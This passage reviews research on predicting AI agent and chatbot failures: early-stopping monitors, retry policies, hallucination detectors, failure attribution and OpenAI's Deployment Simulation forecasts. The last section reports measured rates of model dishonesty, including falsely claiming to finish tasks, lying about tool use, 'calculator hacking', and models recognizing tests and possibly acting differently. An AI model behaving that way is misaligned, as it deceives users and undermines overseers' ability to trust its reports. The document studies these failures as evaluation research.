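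For Qwen3.6-27B, the reported percentages imply that FailFast stopped 67 of 500 test runs, of which 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. This reduces the number of solved issues from 333 to 317. Total token use falls by 20.4%, so each solved issue uses about 16% fewer tokens. The step-count rule loses the same number of successes but saves only about 7% of tokens per solved issue, so FailFast does improve on run length alone. But the comparison doesn't include a policy that skips hard issues from the start, as the best policies in the replays did, and the issue text triggers some of the monitor's alarms.

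### Stopping a benchmark run

Early stopping is easier to justify when nobody needs the agent's work. EarlyEval ends a benchmark run once it can predict the outcome and records the prediction as the result. Shi and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks, where it cut steps by 13% to 26%. Predictions were right for 89% to 97% of the stopped runs, and agents' success rates changed by an average of one or two percentage points. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.959 and 0.994.

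On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 20.4% of runs as likely successes and 14.4% as likely failures. Someone who wants a finished bug fix would usually have to let the likely successes continue.

A predictor trained on other agents' records may stop an unusually strong new agent on tasks it could be the first to solve, because earlier agents usually failed them. On Terminal-Bench, Shi and colleagues removed all runs by the tested agent's language model from the training data and used only predictions of failure. This lowered agents' success rates by 2.0 points on average, but by 4.6 points for one of the top three agents. They recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development and complete runs for published scores.

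### Retrying and switching models

Task difficulty can be the wrong guide to which failures to retry. Shi and Assunção describe a hypothetical model that solves easy issues 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time. If it attempts 50 of each, it will fail about 5 easy issues and 45 hard ones. Retrying the 45 hard issues would solve 4.5 more on average, and retrying the 5 easy ones would solve just as many with a ninth of the attempts. A monitor that mainly recognizes hard issues would flag the 45 hard failures.

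People often cite the oracle gap, the oracle's lead over the best single model, as a reason to switch models. Among seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified, the best solved 76.8% of issues, and 86.8% were solved by at least one model, a gap of 10 points. But as with routers, luck can produce this gap, and a second attempt by the same model may help more than switching. If model A solves any issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6, trying both succeeds 88% of the time, while trying model A twice succeeds 91% of the time.

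Shi and Assunção checked whether chance could explain the real gap. They simulated models and issues with the same abilities and difficulties as the real ones, but gave no model special strengths on particular issues. The simulated gaps were about as large as the real one, so a 10-point gap is no evidence that models have special strengths, though they may still have them.

They then measured the gain from several ways of using more than one model.

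| Policy | Gain in issues solved, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Choose a model for each new issue from its text | 0.41 (−1.83 to 2.85) |
| Choose a model for each issue from past runs of that issue | 0.09 (−0.36 to 0.63) |
| Give every failed issue to a fixed second model | 6.91 (4.67 to 9.15) |

The second row uses repeated runs of older Llama models, and the other rows use the seven recent models. The policy in the last row does not match models to issues, so its gain comes from having a second attempt. The gain also depends on recognizing every failure. A benchmark's hidden tests do that, but a developer's own tests may miss some.

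The repeated runs suggest why retrying helps more than choosing a model carefully. Special strengths of particular models accounted for only 4.6% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between runs accounted for 42%. Such strengths did exist. When the weaker Llama model beat the stronger one on an issue in one half of the runs, it did so again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with 19% in the simulation. But these repeated wins involved only about 15 of 522 issues. Retrying also has limits, because 45% of the recent models' failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved.

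Wang and colleagues tested retries that begin before a run has finished. They made FailFast more sensitive, so that it would stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, and compared two kinds of restart with the same model. A cold restart starts from scratch. Their method, RestartSmart, also starts with an empty history but offers the agent the code edits from the stopped run, which it can inspect, apply or ignore.

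On Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% with the old edits and to 66.8% with cold restarts. Out of 500 runs, these percentages correspond to 333, 359 and 334 successes.

| | Cold restart | Restart with old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped runs that would have failed | 114 | 114 |
| Of these, solved after the restart | 23 | 33 |
| Stopped runs that would have succeeded | 80 | 80 |
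| Of these, failed after the restart | 22 | 7 |
| Net gain | 1 | 26 |

Most of the improvement came from making false alarms less harmful. Both methods responded to the same alarms, so the comparison measures the benefit of keeping the edits, not the monitor's accuracy. Keeping the edits also used 43.8% more tokens than running each issue once, while cold restarts used 18.2% more. A fairer test would give ordinary second attempts the same number of tokens. The gains on two other models were at most 4.0 and 3.0 points, and all the tests used one benchmark and one agent framework.

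### When an accurate critic makes things worse

Interrupting an agent without ending its run can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict after each action whether a run would fail. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks.

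Despite this accuracy, the critic greatly lowered one agent's success rate. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the MiniMax-M2.1 model succeeded 64.0% of the time alone and 38.5% with the best version of the intervention. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, its success rate fell from 46.7% to 16.7%. The best intervention did not change the success rate of another model, GLM-4.7, on HotPotQA.

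Vasudev and colleagues explain such differences with a short formula. Let p be the agent's base rate of failure, r the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

Change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps only if p > d/(r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without it, r is the share of those failing runs that the critic rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. When an agent rarely fails, the critic has few runs to rescue, and most of the runs it could affect are ones it could only spoil.

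They recommend estimating the three rates on about 50 tasks before using a critic. In a trial with the Qwen-3-8B model on simulated household tasks, p was about 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or 82%, which is below p, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings did raise the success rate, from 5.8% to 8.6%. But a 50-task trial gives an imprecise estimate of d, because at a success rate of 11% it includes only five or six successes.

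On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B scored 57% without intervention, 51% when the system used the critic to decide when to intervene, and 49% when it intervened equally often at random. With 100 questions, the two-point difference between the critic and random intervention could easily be chance. Accuracy must still matter to some extent, because a better critic would turn fewer successes into failures. The critic's AUROC pools steps from 21 test tasks, so it may largely reflect which tasks were hard.

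Most of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to give a correct answer. Intervening only in runs that would have failed would gain an estimated 4.0 to 7.7 points across the three models, while running each question twice and always picking the better result would gain 6.7 to 11.0. In practice, selection would be less accurate, but a second complete run does not disturb the first.

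The same advice can also help one model and harm another. Wang and colleagues tested an existing method in which a stronger model sends the agent corrections as it works. The success rate rose by 4.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 3.2 points for the more capable Qwen3.6-27B.

### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools face a similar choice between group and individual predictions. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to predict who would graduate from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that the predictions ranked students fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk.

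It is less clear whether the warnings helped. The researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label, who should otherwise be nearly alike. The label appeared to raise the graduation rate by about 5 points, but the 95% interval ran from −2 to 12. One possible reason is that the state gave schools no set rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

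Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They fitted boosted trees to about 160,000 students' records, once with all the features and once with only facts about the school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. The second model is still a learned predictor, but like a rate table it gives the same score to every student in the same setting. They tested both models on 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% that each model scored lowest, matching the share that the state labeled high-risk. The graduation rate was 61% in the group picked by individual scores and 68% in the group picked by school and district scores.

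If help adds 5 percentage points to any struggling student's chance of graduating, giving it to either group of 4,400 students would produce about 220 more graduates. The argument depends on this assumption. If help instead worked for a fixed share of the students who would otherwise not graduate, the gain would be about 22% larger in the group chosen by individual scores, because 39% of that group did not graduate on time, compared with 32% of the other.

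School and district scores can also guide actions that individual scores cannot, such as reducing class sizes or improving buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that these scores offer a much more practical way to improve graduation rates. Their main weakness is that they miss struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the test students had less than a 90% chance of graduating under the individual model but were not classed as high-risk by the school and district scores. The approach works in Wisconsin because its districts are highly segregated by income and race, and the researchers warn against assuming the same of places such as New York City.

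## Predicting which outputs are wrong or will be flagged

A doctor choosing which of a chatbot's answers to check needs a detector, which gives each answer its own risk score, because a single base rate is the same for every answer. Most research on detectors concerns hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or add details the user never gave. Some very simple scores, including the length of the answer, are alternatives to trained detectors for finding hallucinations.

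### How detectors score one answer

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, divide detectors into three families. The first uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens it writes. For an answer of L tokens, these multiply to

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

One predictor treats a low product of token probabilities as a sign of error, but the product falls with every extra token. Five tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.59, and 50 such tokens give 0.005. Perplexity, a related score, averages over the tokens, which removes most of this effect.

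The second family asks the model the same question several times. Semantic entropy sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

Semantic entropy = −Σ s ln s

where s is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all name the same city, the entropy is 0. If seven name one city, two another and one a third, it is 0.80. A model that keeps changing its answer probably does not know it, but a model that makes the same mistake every time also scores 0.

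Detectors in the third family are learned predictors, such as probes fitted to the model's hidden states. Training them requires a set of answers already labeled right or wrong.

### Labels that depend on length

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many researchers label them with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. They commonly count any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model gives a correct twelve-word sentence containing her name, the sentence includes the whole reference, but only two of its twelve words match. It therefore scores 0.29 and is labeled a hallucination.

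*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which is unrelated to Hand's paper, reports how detectors perform when the labels are better. The researchers tested two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three sets of factual questions. They labeled the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. On 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed, the agreement score with human raters was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L.

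The table gives average AUROCs. EigenScore compares the hidden states of several sampled answers.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

The largest reported loss, 45.9%, is for perplexity with Mistral on one set of questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the drop divided by the final AUROC. As a share of the starting AUROC, the loss is 31%, and the detector's advantage over chance fell by about three quarters. But perplexity and semantic entropy lost nothing on average with Llama, so the loss varies considerably even between two small models.

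The researchers then compared the detectors with three scores based only on length. They computed these AUROCs using the judge's labels and included five example answers in the models' prompts.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
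| Spread in length of the sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Length never beat the best detector, but it matched or beat some of the others. EigenScore may largely be measuring length, since the two had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89. The best length score differed between the models, so someone choosing in advance would not have known which one to use. The length of a single answer can be calculated without sampling more answers, but the other two length scores require several, as semantic entropy does.

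### Wrong answers and flagged answers

Santilli and colleagues got a less favorable result for length. They tested eight detectors with four models, four datasets and seven ways of labeling answers. Length did well when the labels came from word overlap but ranked last when they came from a language-model judge. Of the labeling methods, the judges agreed best with human ratings of 450 of the answers.

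The two studies used different prompts and models, which may explain the disagreement. Another possible reason is that *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations. A polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date, so length would help identify it. Length is a sensible baseline for a new detector, but it may not be a strong one.

Santilli and colleagues also prove a general result about labeling errors. Errors unrelated to the detector's scores pull AUROCs towards 0.5 without favoring any detector. But if the errors depend on something that also affects a detector's scores, such as length, they can make that detector look better or worse than it is.

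Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, half of the answers are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. A filter flags every wrong answer and every long one, 600 in all. Length then predicts the filter's flags with an AUROC of 0.92 but wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.50.

Errors and flags can both be worth predicting. A company that has to staff a review queue needs to know how many answers its filter will flag, so patterns in what the filter flags are useful to it. But an accurate forecast of flags is not evidence that anyone can predict errors. Replacing the filter with a language-model judge reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, especially if the same model also supplies the detector's scores.

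### Do probes beat simpler scores?

A probe can also do well by learning what is effectively a table of error rates by question type. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, give the example of a model that is strong in science and weak in history. A probe could predict many of that model's errors just by recognizing the subject. Question format also helps predict errors, because a guess is right half the time on a two-choice question and almost never on an open one.

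Seo and colleagues estimated how much of a predictor's success comes from such facts about the question and subtracted it from the total. They found that existing methods relied heavily on these facts, and that methods that did so transferred poorly to new kinds of questions. Task difficulty causes the same problem in a pooled AUROC. A table of error rates by subject and question format would be a natural baseline.

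Probes have outperformed the model's own token probabilities in some comparisons and done worse in others. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the model's confidence in its output outperformed a probe on most of the models tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. However, the probe had the advantage of working before the model had written anything.

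*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports that a probe and a fitted measure of a model's uncertainty were nearly tied at predicting which of 135 families of physics problems would expose the model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. The probe's Brier score was slightly better, at 0.204 against 0.214.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), perplexity and entropy had average AUROCs of about 0.53 on three models with around 7 billion parameters, while simple linear probes reached 0.92 to 0.96 on related models. However, the paper used prepared pairs of examples and notes that some detectors were not designed for those conditions. A model's uncertainty about text that someone else prepared may be a poor guide to its uncertainty when it writes its own answer.

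### Two cases where learned detectors help

Trained detectors have their clearest advantage on a narrower problem, detecting hallucinated values in tool calls. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studied agents that call software tools, for example to book a flight. If the user never gave a date and the agent fills one in anyway, the call contains a hallucinated value even if the date is plausible.

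Their detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's own language model. It processes the same tokens as the agent and, once the call is complete, identifies any value the user did not supply. They trained it on 16,000 examples and tested it on tools that were not in the training data, then on a separate collection of tasks. The table gives AUROCs for the Qwen3-4B model.

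| Detector | Unseen tools | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |
| Separate language model, trained on the same examples | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Whether the value appears in the conversation | 0.670 | 0.731 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |

The test for the probe and the entropy scores was slightly easier because it left out calls to the wrong tool, so an unfair comparison is unlikely to explain the gap. Entropy did badly because the agent often invented values with confidence. Word matching did badly because 51% of the invented values on unseen tools appeared somewhere in the conversation, often in connection with something else.

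Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also checked whether length could explain the result. They divided the calls into four equal groups by length, and the Latent Critic beat the separate language model in every group. On the longest tenth of calls, the Latent Critic scored 0.865 and the language model scored 0.803, but that tenth had only 31 calls, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

They did not test length as a detector, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The share of faulty calls, which had either an invented value or the wrong tool, was 45%, 61%, 58% and 70% in the four groups, from shortest to longest. Predicting faulty calls from those rates alone would give an AUROC of about 0.60, while the Latent Critic scored at least 0.955 within each group.

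The advantage was smaller with another model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B. On the separate collection, the Latent Critic scored 0.649 and the separate language model scored 0.630. A trained detector can therefore have a clear advantage with one model and little with another when the tasks change.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tried to predict failure before the model starts to answer. They damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their letters or inserting irrelevant sentences. They then used a linear probe on the model's first-layer hidden state to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The probe's average AUROC was 0.78 across five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

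When the probe flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, it caught 16% to 33% of the failures, and 58% to 77% of its flags were right. Flagging 10% at random would catch 10% of failures. The reported figures imply that 17% to 47% of all prompts led to failures, so random flags would have been right at that rate.

These results pool prompts with 10% to 100% of the text damaged. More damage causes more failures, and hidden states reveal damage almost perfectly, so the probe may partly measure how damaged the prompt is. Garg and Beck controlled for this in their small arithmetic models by testing each level of damage separately, but the 16% to 33% comes from the pooled data. Comparing the probe with a table of failure rates by type and amount of damage would show how much the probe adds.

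### Detecting a failure is easier than warning of it

A detector that works while a model is writing could stop a bad answer partway through. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested such detectors on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models and marked where each loop began. They set each detector's threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger an alarm.

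The study compared trained probes with six untrained rules and with alarms raised at random. In the table, "early" is the share of a monitor's first alarms on looping responses that came before the loop. The adapted probe also adjusts how the model processes the text, which requires extra computation.

| Monitor | AUROC: Apertus | Llama | Mistral | Early: Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
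| Random alarms | 0.890 | 0.881 | 0.903 | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Response has reached the length limit | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of recent tokens that repeat | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Probe | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 72% | 58% | 39% |

Even random token scores had an AUROC of about 0.89, because each response's score is its highest token score and a longer response has more chances to get a high one. A looping response has 4,096 tokens. If a healthy one has 500, the looping response contains the highest random score with probability 4,096/4,596, or 89%.

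The length rule had a nearly perfect AUROC because every looping response hits the length limit and few others do. But it flags a response only at the last token, which is too late to intervene.

The probes were clearly better than the untrained rules at giving warnings on Apertus and Llama. The ordinary probe's median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop on Apertus and 137 before on Llama, but 108 tokens after the loop started on Mistral. The probes still gave more early warnings on Mistral than the untrained rules did, but most of the probes' alarms were late, and two of the repetition rules flagged more of the loop itself.

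The advantage also depended on familiar prompts. On prompts from two sources that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, the share of early alarms from the ordinary probe fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Part of the signal on familiar prompts may again reflect length, since loops on Apertus and Llama usually began after a healthy response would have ended.

The Latent Critic also detects problems rather than predicting them. Its average confidence that a value was invented was 16% after the agent had chosen a tool and 95% once the agent had written the name of the missing value. That is still early enough for the system to block the call before carrying it out.

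### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a failed run, a developer wants to know which step went wrong. Benchmarks for this task often insert an error into a run so that the faulty step is known. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) asked how well a predictor could identify that step from the structure of the run, without checking whether any step was correct.

Who&When Pro is a benchmark with 6,257 text runs by eight agent systems. A rule that always guessed the same step for a given system, either the last or the next-to-last, located the error correctly 51.4% of the time, with the position for each system chosen using other runs. The rule uses only where errors tend to occur. It would predict real failures well if they occurred in the same places, but the positions in this benchmark partly reflect where the errors were inserted.

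For one system, ALFAgent, the position rule found only two of the 311 errors, but a rule that chose the last step with any written reasoning found 310. This worked because the method of inserting errors had left the later steps without reasoning. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% of the errors.

Training on these labels made models depend on the clue. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models, which then found at least 99.7% of the errors. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 or 99 points in two trials, and the larger model's fell by 31 and 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9 points.

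Another benchmark, AFTraj, has 108 failures with inserted errors and 55 natural ones, which agents made on their own. A classifier that used only the words of the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. The classifier scored 65.7% on inserted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on natural failures, compared with 54.5%. GPT-4.1 would have scored higher overall if inserted errors had made up a smaller share of the benchmark.

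Structure can still help with natural failures. In a separate test on 320 of them, a classifier that used only each turn's role, position, length and formatting picked the faulty turn 63.1% of the time, versus 58.1% for one that used the words. So even developers concerned only with natural failures should compare a learned judge with a table of where past errors occurred.

### When bad outputs are rare

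Many of the tests above contain a large share of failures, but in normal use one output in a thousand may be bad. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are bad, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the good outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or 8%, are right. In general,

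Share of flags that are right = p × C / (p × C + (1 − p) × F)

where p is the base rate of bad outputs, C the share of them that the detector catches, and F its false-alarm rate. For half of the flags to be right, F would have to fall to 0.09%.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged output. If a person reviews it, the detector is very useful, because the reviewer finds one bad output in every 12 flags instead of one in every 1,000 outputs. If the system blocks flagged outputs automatically, it blocks 999 good outputs to stop 90 bad ones.

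The Latent Critic caught 38.7% of invented values on unseen tools at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In that test, where 35% of calls contained an invented value, about 95% of its flags would be right. If only one call in a thousand contained one, fewer than 4% of its flags would be right, although its AUROC would be unchanged.

Tests with a few hundred cases also cannot measure such low false-alarm rates well. The Latent Critic's test had about 197 calls without an invented value, so a 1% rate means two false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. A tester would need more than 3,300 good outputs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.09%.

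A rate table can make the detector more useful. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad outputs come from 10,000 medical questions. If the team uses the detector only on those questions, it catches 72 bad outputs with 99 false alarms, and 42% of its flags are right. Using it on the other 90,000 outputs as well would catch 18 more bad ones but add 900 false alarms.

A second detector could check the flagged outputs. If it had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 81 bad outputs and 10 good ones would remain flagged, so 89% of the final flags would be right. Two detectors that both react to length would do much worse, because both would flag many of the same good outputs.

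When most flags are false alarms, the number of flags depends mainly on how often the filter flags good outputs. If the number of bad outputs doubled from 100 to 200, flags would rise only 8%, from 1,089 to 1,178. A forecast that next month's flag rate will equal this month's could therefore look very accurate while missing a doubling of actual failures.

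## Deployed systems: forecasting how often failures will occur

Before releasing a new model, a developer wants to know how often it will break content rules, make up facts or misreport its own work. In 2026, OpenAI researchers compared the previous-rate baseline, which assumes the new model will fail as often as the preceding one, with a far more elaborate method. They found no evidence that the elaborate method was more accurate overall.

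### How Deployment Simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replays past conversations through a new model. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages to the current model, along with the conversation up to each message, and replace the current model's reply with one from the new model. Another language model, the grader, then checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. If it finds harassment in 37 of 100,000 replies, the forecast for harassment is 37 per 100,000. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, so the forecast and the outcome use the same definition of failure.

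Eleven of the 20 categories concern unsafe or disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing tool results. One of them is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests than traditional tests are, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

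Deployment Simulation resembles a learned predictor in that it takes much more work and uses much more information than a base rate. It records how the new model behaves, while the previous-rate baseline contains no information about that model. Deployment Simulation is not strictly a learned predictor, though, because nobody fits it to past failures.

The main test used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4, then checked the forecasts against about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026. This sample came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and it excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

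### The three pre-registered hypotheses

Williams and colleagues pre-registered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4:

1. Simulation forecasts are more accurate than the previous-rate baseline.
2. Simulation forecasts are more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
3. No new kind of misaligned behavior occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies.

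They scored the first two by log loss. For each category, they subtracted the baseline's log loss from the simulation's, then averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. They therefore recomputed the average for every possible combination of signs and counted how often it favored simulation at least as strongly as the actual average did. For the nine categories with Challenging Prompts, this happened in 24 of the 512 combinations, which gives a p-value of 0.047.

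The forecasts went through three versions. "Wins" are categories in which simulation had the lower log loss.

| Version | Wins against previous rate | p | Wins against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release (March 6) | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Updated (April 20) | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team updated its forecasts in April, after GPT-5.4's release, when it had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so they made the updated forecasts without knowing the results. The update did not help in every category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at the release, gives an estimate for harassment equivalent to 46.6 per 100,000. The updated forecast was 36.5 and the observed rate was 63.4, so the earlier estimate seems to have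 been closer, if the grading was the same.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, both favoring simulation. A coding error had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With both corrected, the first hypothesis had no support. The second had a p-value just under 0.05, but Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The forecasts made before release supported neither hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

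Challenging Prompts was also a weak opponent. To turn its failure rates into production rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

The two numbers α and β were estimated from only three earlier models. A learned predictor with so little data is likely to make large errors, and this one forecast 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 when the observed rate was 11.4. The previous rate, 13.3, was much closer. Previous rates were closer than the fitted estimates in five of the nine categories, so the fact that simulation beat the fitted estimates is little reason to prefer it to a base rate.

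### Why the previous rate was hard to beat

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column is the previous-rate forecast.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
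| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Many rates barely changed between the two models, so a no-change forecast was nearly right for them. The simulation has errors even when rates stay the same. It was closer than the no-change forecast in only three of the nine categories whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 whose rates changed more.

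OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, emphasizes the categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 and leaves out the overall result. This selection puts the previous-rate baseline at a disadvantage, because it predicts no change and so must be wrong by at least that factor in each of those categories. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

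The simulation is only a weak guide to this. Williams and colleagues list simulated and observed changes for nine content categories across three releases, or 27 cases. By their rounded figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases. Changes that large occurred in seven of those cases and in six of the other 15. A developer who used the simulation only when it forecast a large change would therefore have missed six of the 13 large changes.

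Simulation has a clearer advantage in predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, which a no-change forecast cannot do. Among the 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in seven. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports these results as 92% and 54%, without mentioning the previous-rate baseline. Three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were for extremism, where no model had failed the test, so the result was a tie each time. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

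Two other results are weaker evidence for simulation than they seem. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehavior are about a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the previous rate, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

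### What the score rewards

Log loss gives more influence to common failures. Simulation lost more on fabricated facts than its net loss across all 20 categories, so it would have come out ahead without that category. It would have done much worse without the category for lying about tools, its largest success. The result depends heavily on a few categories, and with only 20 of them, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for either method.

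Rare failures hardly affect the score, even if they are serious. Extremism became about five times as common, and simulation predicted part of the increase. But its gain over the previous rate on extremism was only about 1/73 of its loss on fabricated facts. A developer mainly worried about rare and dangerous outputs would want to weight the categories by harm or judge each one separately.

Williams and colleagues say they care most about errors that are large relative to the true rate. By that measure, their worst miss was calculator hacking. Simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was about 21 times higher, at 35.2. GPT-5.2's observed rate would have been a closer forecast, too low by a factor of about three. Anyone comparing that rate with the simulated one would have expected calculator hacking to become much rarer, but it became more common.

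To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. A faithful simulation would have produced the same failure rates as production, but the rates often differed. This mismatch explained most of the largest errors, and without it the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the production system's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

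### Combining simulation with the previous rate

The two forecasts have different information. The previous rate comes from real use but from the wrong model, while simulation uses the right model in an imperfect copy of real use. One way to combine them is to simulate both models and apply the change between them to the old production rate:

Forecast = previous production rate × (simulated rate of new model / simulated rate of old model)

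If the simulation misses half of all cases for both models, the error cancels out in the ratio of their simulated rates. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000. Multiplying the earlier production rate of 17.8 by that ratio gives a forecast of 31, which is closer to the observed 39 than either the new simulated rate or the earlier production rate alone.

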